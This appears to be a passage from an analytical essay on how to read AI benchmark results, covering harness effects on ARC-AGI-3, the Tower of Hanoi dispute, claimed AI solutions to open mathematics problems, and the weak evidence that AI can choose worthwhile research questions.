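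TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many news reports compared this 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 96.7% even with reasoning set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum reasoning without them.

OpenAI had raised the issue in July. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, the official test discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after every action, and the model scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning and condensed long histories. OpenAI claims only a threefold gain in the title of its own post, *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), so 7.8% and 38.3%, which differ nearly fivefold, may not be directly comparable. Chollet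 accepted that general-purpose settings available to every customer were fair, as long as developers had not made them for the benchmark.

The apparent inability to handle new problems was therefore partly an inability to remember earlier moves. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also find these games very hard.

A software harness written for particular games can supply a skill that the model lacks. In one variant of a public game, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% when it used a harness designed by people who knew some of the games. In another game, it scored 0% with or without that harness.

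Training aimed at this type of game could also explain part of Claude Opus 5's gain on ARC-AGI-3. *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, published by The Decoder, notes that Anthropic developed the model after the benchmark's format became public. Opus 5 improved on its predecessor far less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games built by Guanghan Ning. It did very well at a Witness game with common mechanics, but worse than its predecessor at one that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used.

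The 2026 competition gives another reason for caution. Faisal reports that the winning system on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56% on a different set of private games. Competitors can build systems specifically for the contest, so a system can outscore Astra without being able to do most cognitive work. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects more generally that a test built around one class of puzzle may end up measuring aptitude for that class.

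### Fewer moves than people

Astra's results still contradict the foundation's prediction that AI systems would need many more actions than people even in the games they could solve. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. It kept notes on objects, rules and plans in a compact notation it had made up for each game. That is hard to reconcile with the view that it was looking up stored moves.

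*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) presented action counts as a way to formally compare how efficiently people and AI learn, but action counts cover only part of Chollet's definition. A model can compute for any length of time between moves without losing points, and the score doesn't account for anything the model learned before the game began. Astra learned each game in fewer moves than a person, but only after training on vastly more data than anyone reads in a lifetime. The number of moves may well matter more to an employer, since the training has already happened.

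The foundation calls Astra's result a major milestone but does not claim the model is AGI. The foundation's games follow fixed rules and have definite endings, and it is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

### A collapse that was partly the test's

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), researchers at Apple, claimed a different barrier in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They gave reasoning models puzzles whose difficulty they could gradually raise. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, the models' accuracy fell to zero. The models also began to write less reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, and giving them the correct procedure did not help much.

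Alex Lawsen replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that the test had caused some of these failures. Some versions of another puzzle, a river-crossing problem, had no solution, yet the scoring counted every answer to them as wrong. In the Tower of Hanoi, a model had to list every move. Solving it with *n* discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so fifteen discs take 32,767, too many for the models to write out. When Lawsen asked instead for a short program to print the moves, the models he tried could write one.

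The reply doesn't explain why the models were already failing at around ten discs, where the answer has 1,023 moves and should fit within their limits. Small uncorrected errors could explain that, since they compound as in LeCun's formula. With a 99% chance of getting each move right, a model would complete all 1,023 moves only about once in 29,000 attempts. A model that understood the puzzle but made occasional slips could therefore score zero. The Apple paper found a real weakness in carrying out long procedures by hand, but it didn't show that the reasoning was an illusion.

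### Solving open problems in mathematics

Like puzzles, the problems in FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of the mathematics benchmark that Todd used for his forecasts, have answers that their designers already know. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI claimed that *GPT-6 Astra* had solved 98% of a version that Epoch AI had corrected after the launch. The problems are new to the model, but a mathematician has chosen each one knowing that it can be solved, and a program can check the answer.

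Open problems come closer to original research because nobody has an answer to copy. The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand, and many are now listed on a website run by Thomas Bloom, another mathematician. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of them. Bloom explained that GPT-5 had found published solutions he hadn't known about, which made it a useful literature search but not original research.

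Claims since then have been much stronger. In July 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture. The conjecture, which dates from the 1970s, says that any network that stays connected when any single link is cut has a collection of loops that together use every link exactly twice. In September OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had produced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and in October it published 722 manuscripts from the same model.

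Many of these manuscripts come with formal proofs in the language Lean. If a proof passes the computer check, there is little room for a logical mistake, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, that the result is new and that it matters. OpenAI acknowledges that results without a formal proof could contain errors. It withdrew or revised 17 manuscripts the next day, or 2.4% of the total, and that share is a minimum because mathematicians need months to read so many papers.

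If even a modest share of these results hold up, the literal claim that models can only reproduce what they have seen is false. The proofs may combine known techniques in new ways, but so do most proofs by human mathematicians. A critic could still argue that models don't invent new concepts or open up new fields. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper roughly agrees, saying that innovation that changes a field's basic approach is still well out of reach. It predicts that reasoning models will automate a field when they have enough knowledge of it and an exact way to check answers. Mathematics meets both conditions better than almost any other subject, so success there is weak evidence of what models can do in history, management or most experimental science.

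A count of solved problems also gives little information about the success rate. If a model tries 1,000 open problems and solves 700, a mathematician can give it almost any problem with some confidence. If it tries 50,000 and solves 700, it succeeds 1.4% of the time and may be finding the problems that were easy but neglected. Both results would be valuable, but only the first would suggest that the model could replace a mathematician who has to solve a particular problem.

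### Choosing what to work on

In all these tests, someone else chose the problem. Professionals often have to decide which problem is worth solving and what would count as a good answer, and there is much less evidence about how well AI does this.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

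Because the papers were unpublished, the agents couldn't have copied the answers. But there were only two cases, and researchers may judge an approach to their own question harshly if it differs from theirs. The agents also failed even though people had given them the questions, and the test didn't measure whether they could find good questions themselves.

In OpenAI's November report, the company's researchers said that most of the core ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra came from people, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Post-training and safety researchers credited people with all of the core ideas, although models helped carry them out. Pretraining researchers developed some ideas with the coding agent Codex, and one said that Codex had suggested important ones. Staff also think they are still better than AI at choosing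 promising directions and at judging the quality of code, data and scientific writing. One pretraining researcher agreed but was not at all sure that this would last.

These reports are opinions, and researchers may overrate their own contribution. It can also be hard to tell who had an idea first in a long exchange with an agent. But the reports are consistent with METR's finding that models produced no useful designs for new evaluations, and with OpenAI's statement in September that people still set its research priorities.

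An AI system with weak judgement may still be able to do research by trying more ideas, but this is more practical in some fields than in others. Suppose one in ten of a good researcher's ideas works, compared with one in 50 of a model's. The model then needs five times as many experiments for each success. That may be practical in mathematics, where a failed proof uses only some computing time. It is harder when each experiment requires training a large model, which can cost millions of dollars, or in medicine, where a failed trial can take years.

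AI systems have clearly improved at solving problems posed to them, as measured by ARC scores, FrontierMath and the time horizon. No comparable series of measurements exists for their ability to choose worthwhile problems. The evidence on that ability consists of a few failures and the impressions of researchers at one company, and neither provides a trend to extrapolate.

A company could start such a series by having its researchers and each new model rank the same list of proposed experiments, then running every experiment and comparing the rankings with the results. Developers might also be able to train this kind of judgement by using the results as a reward in reinforcement learning. This would work best for experiments that take days. If the value of a research direction became clear only after five years, a developer would have released many new models before learning whether the first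 one had chosen well.
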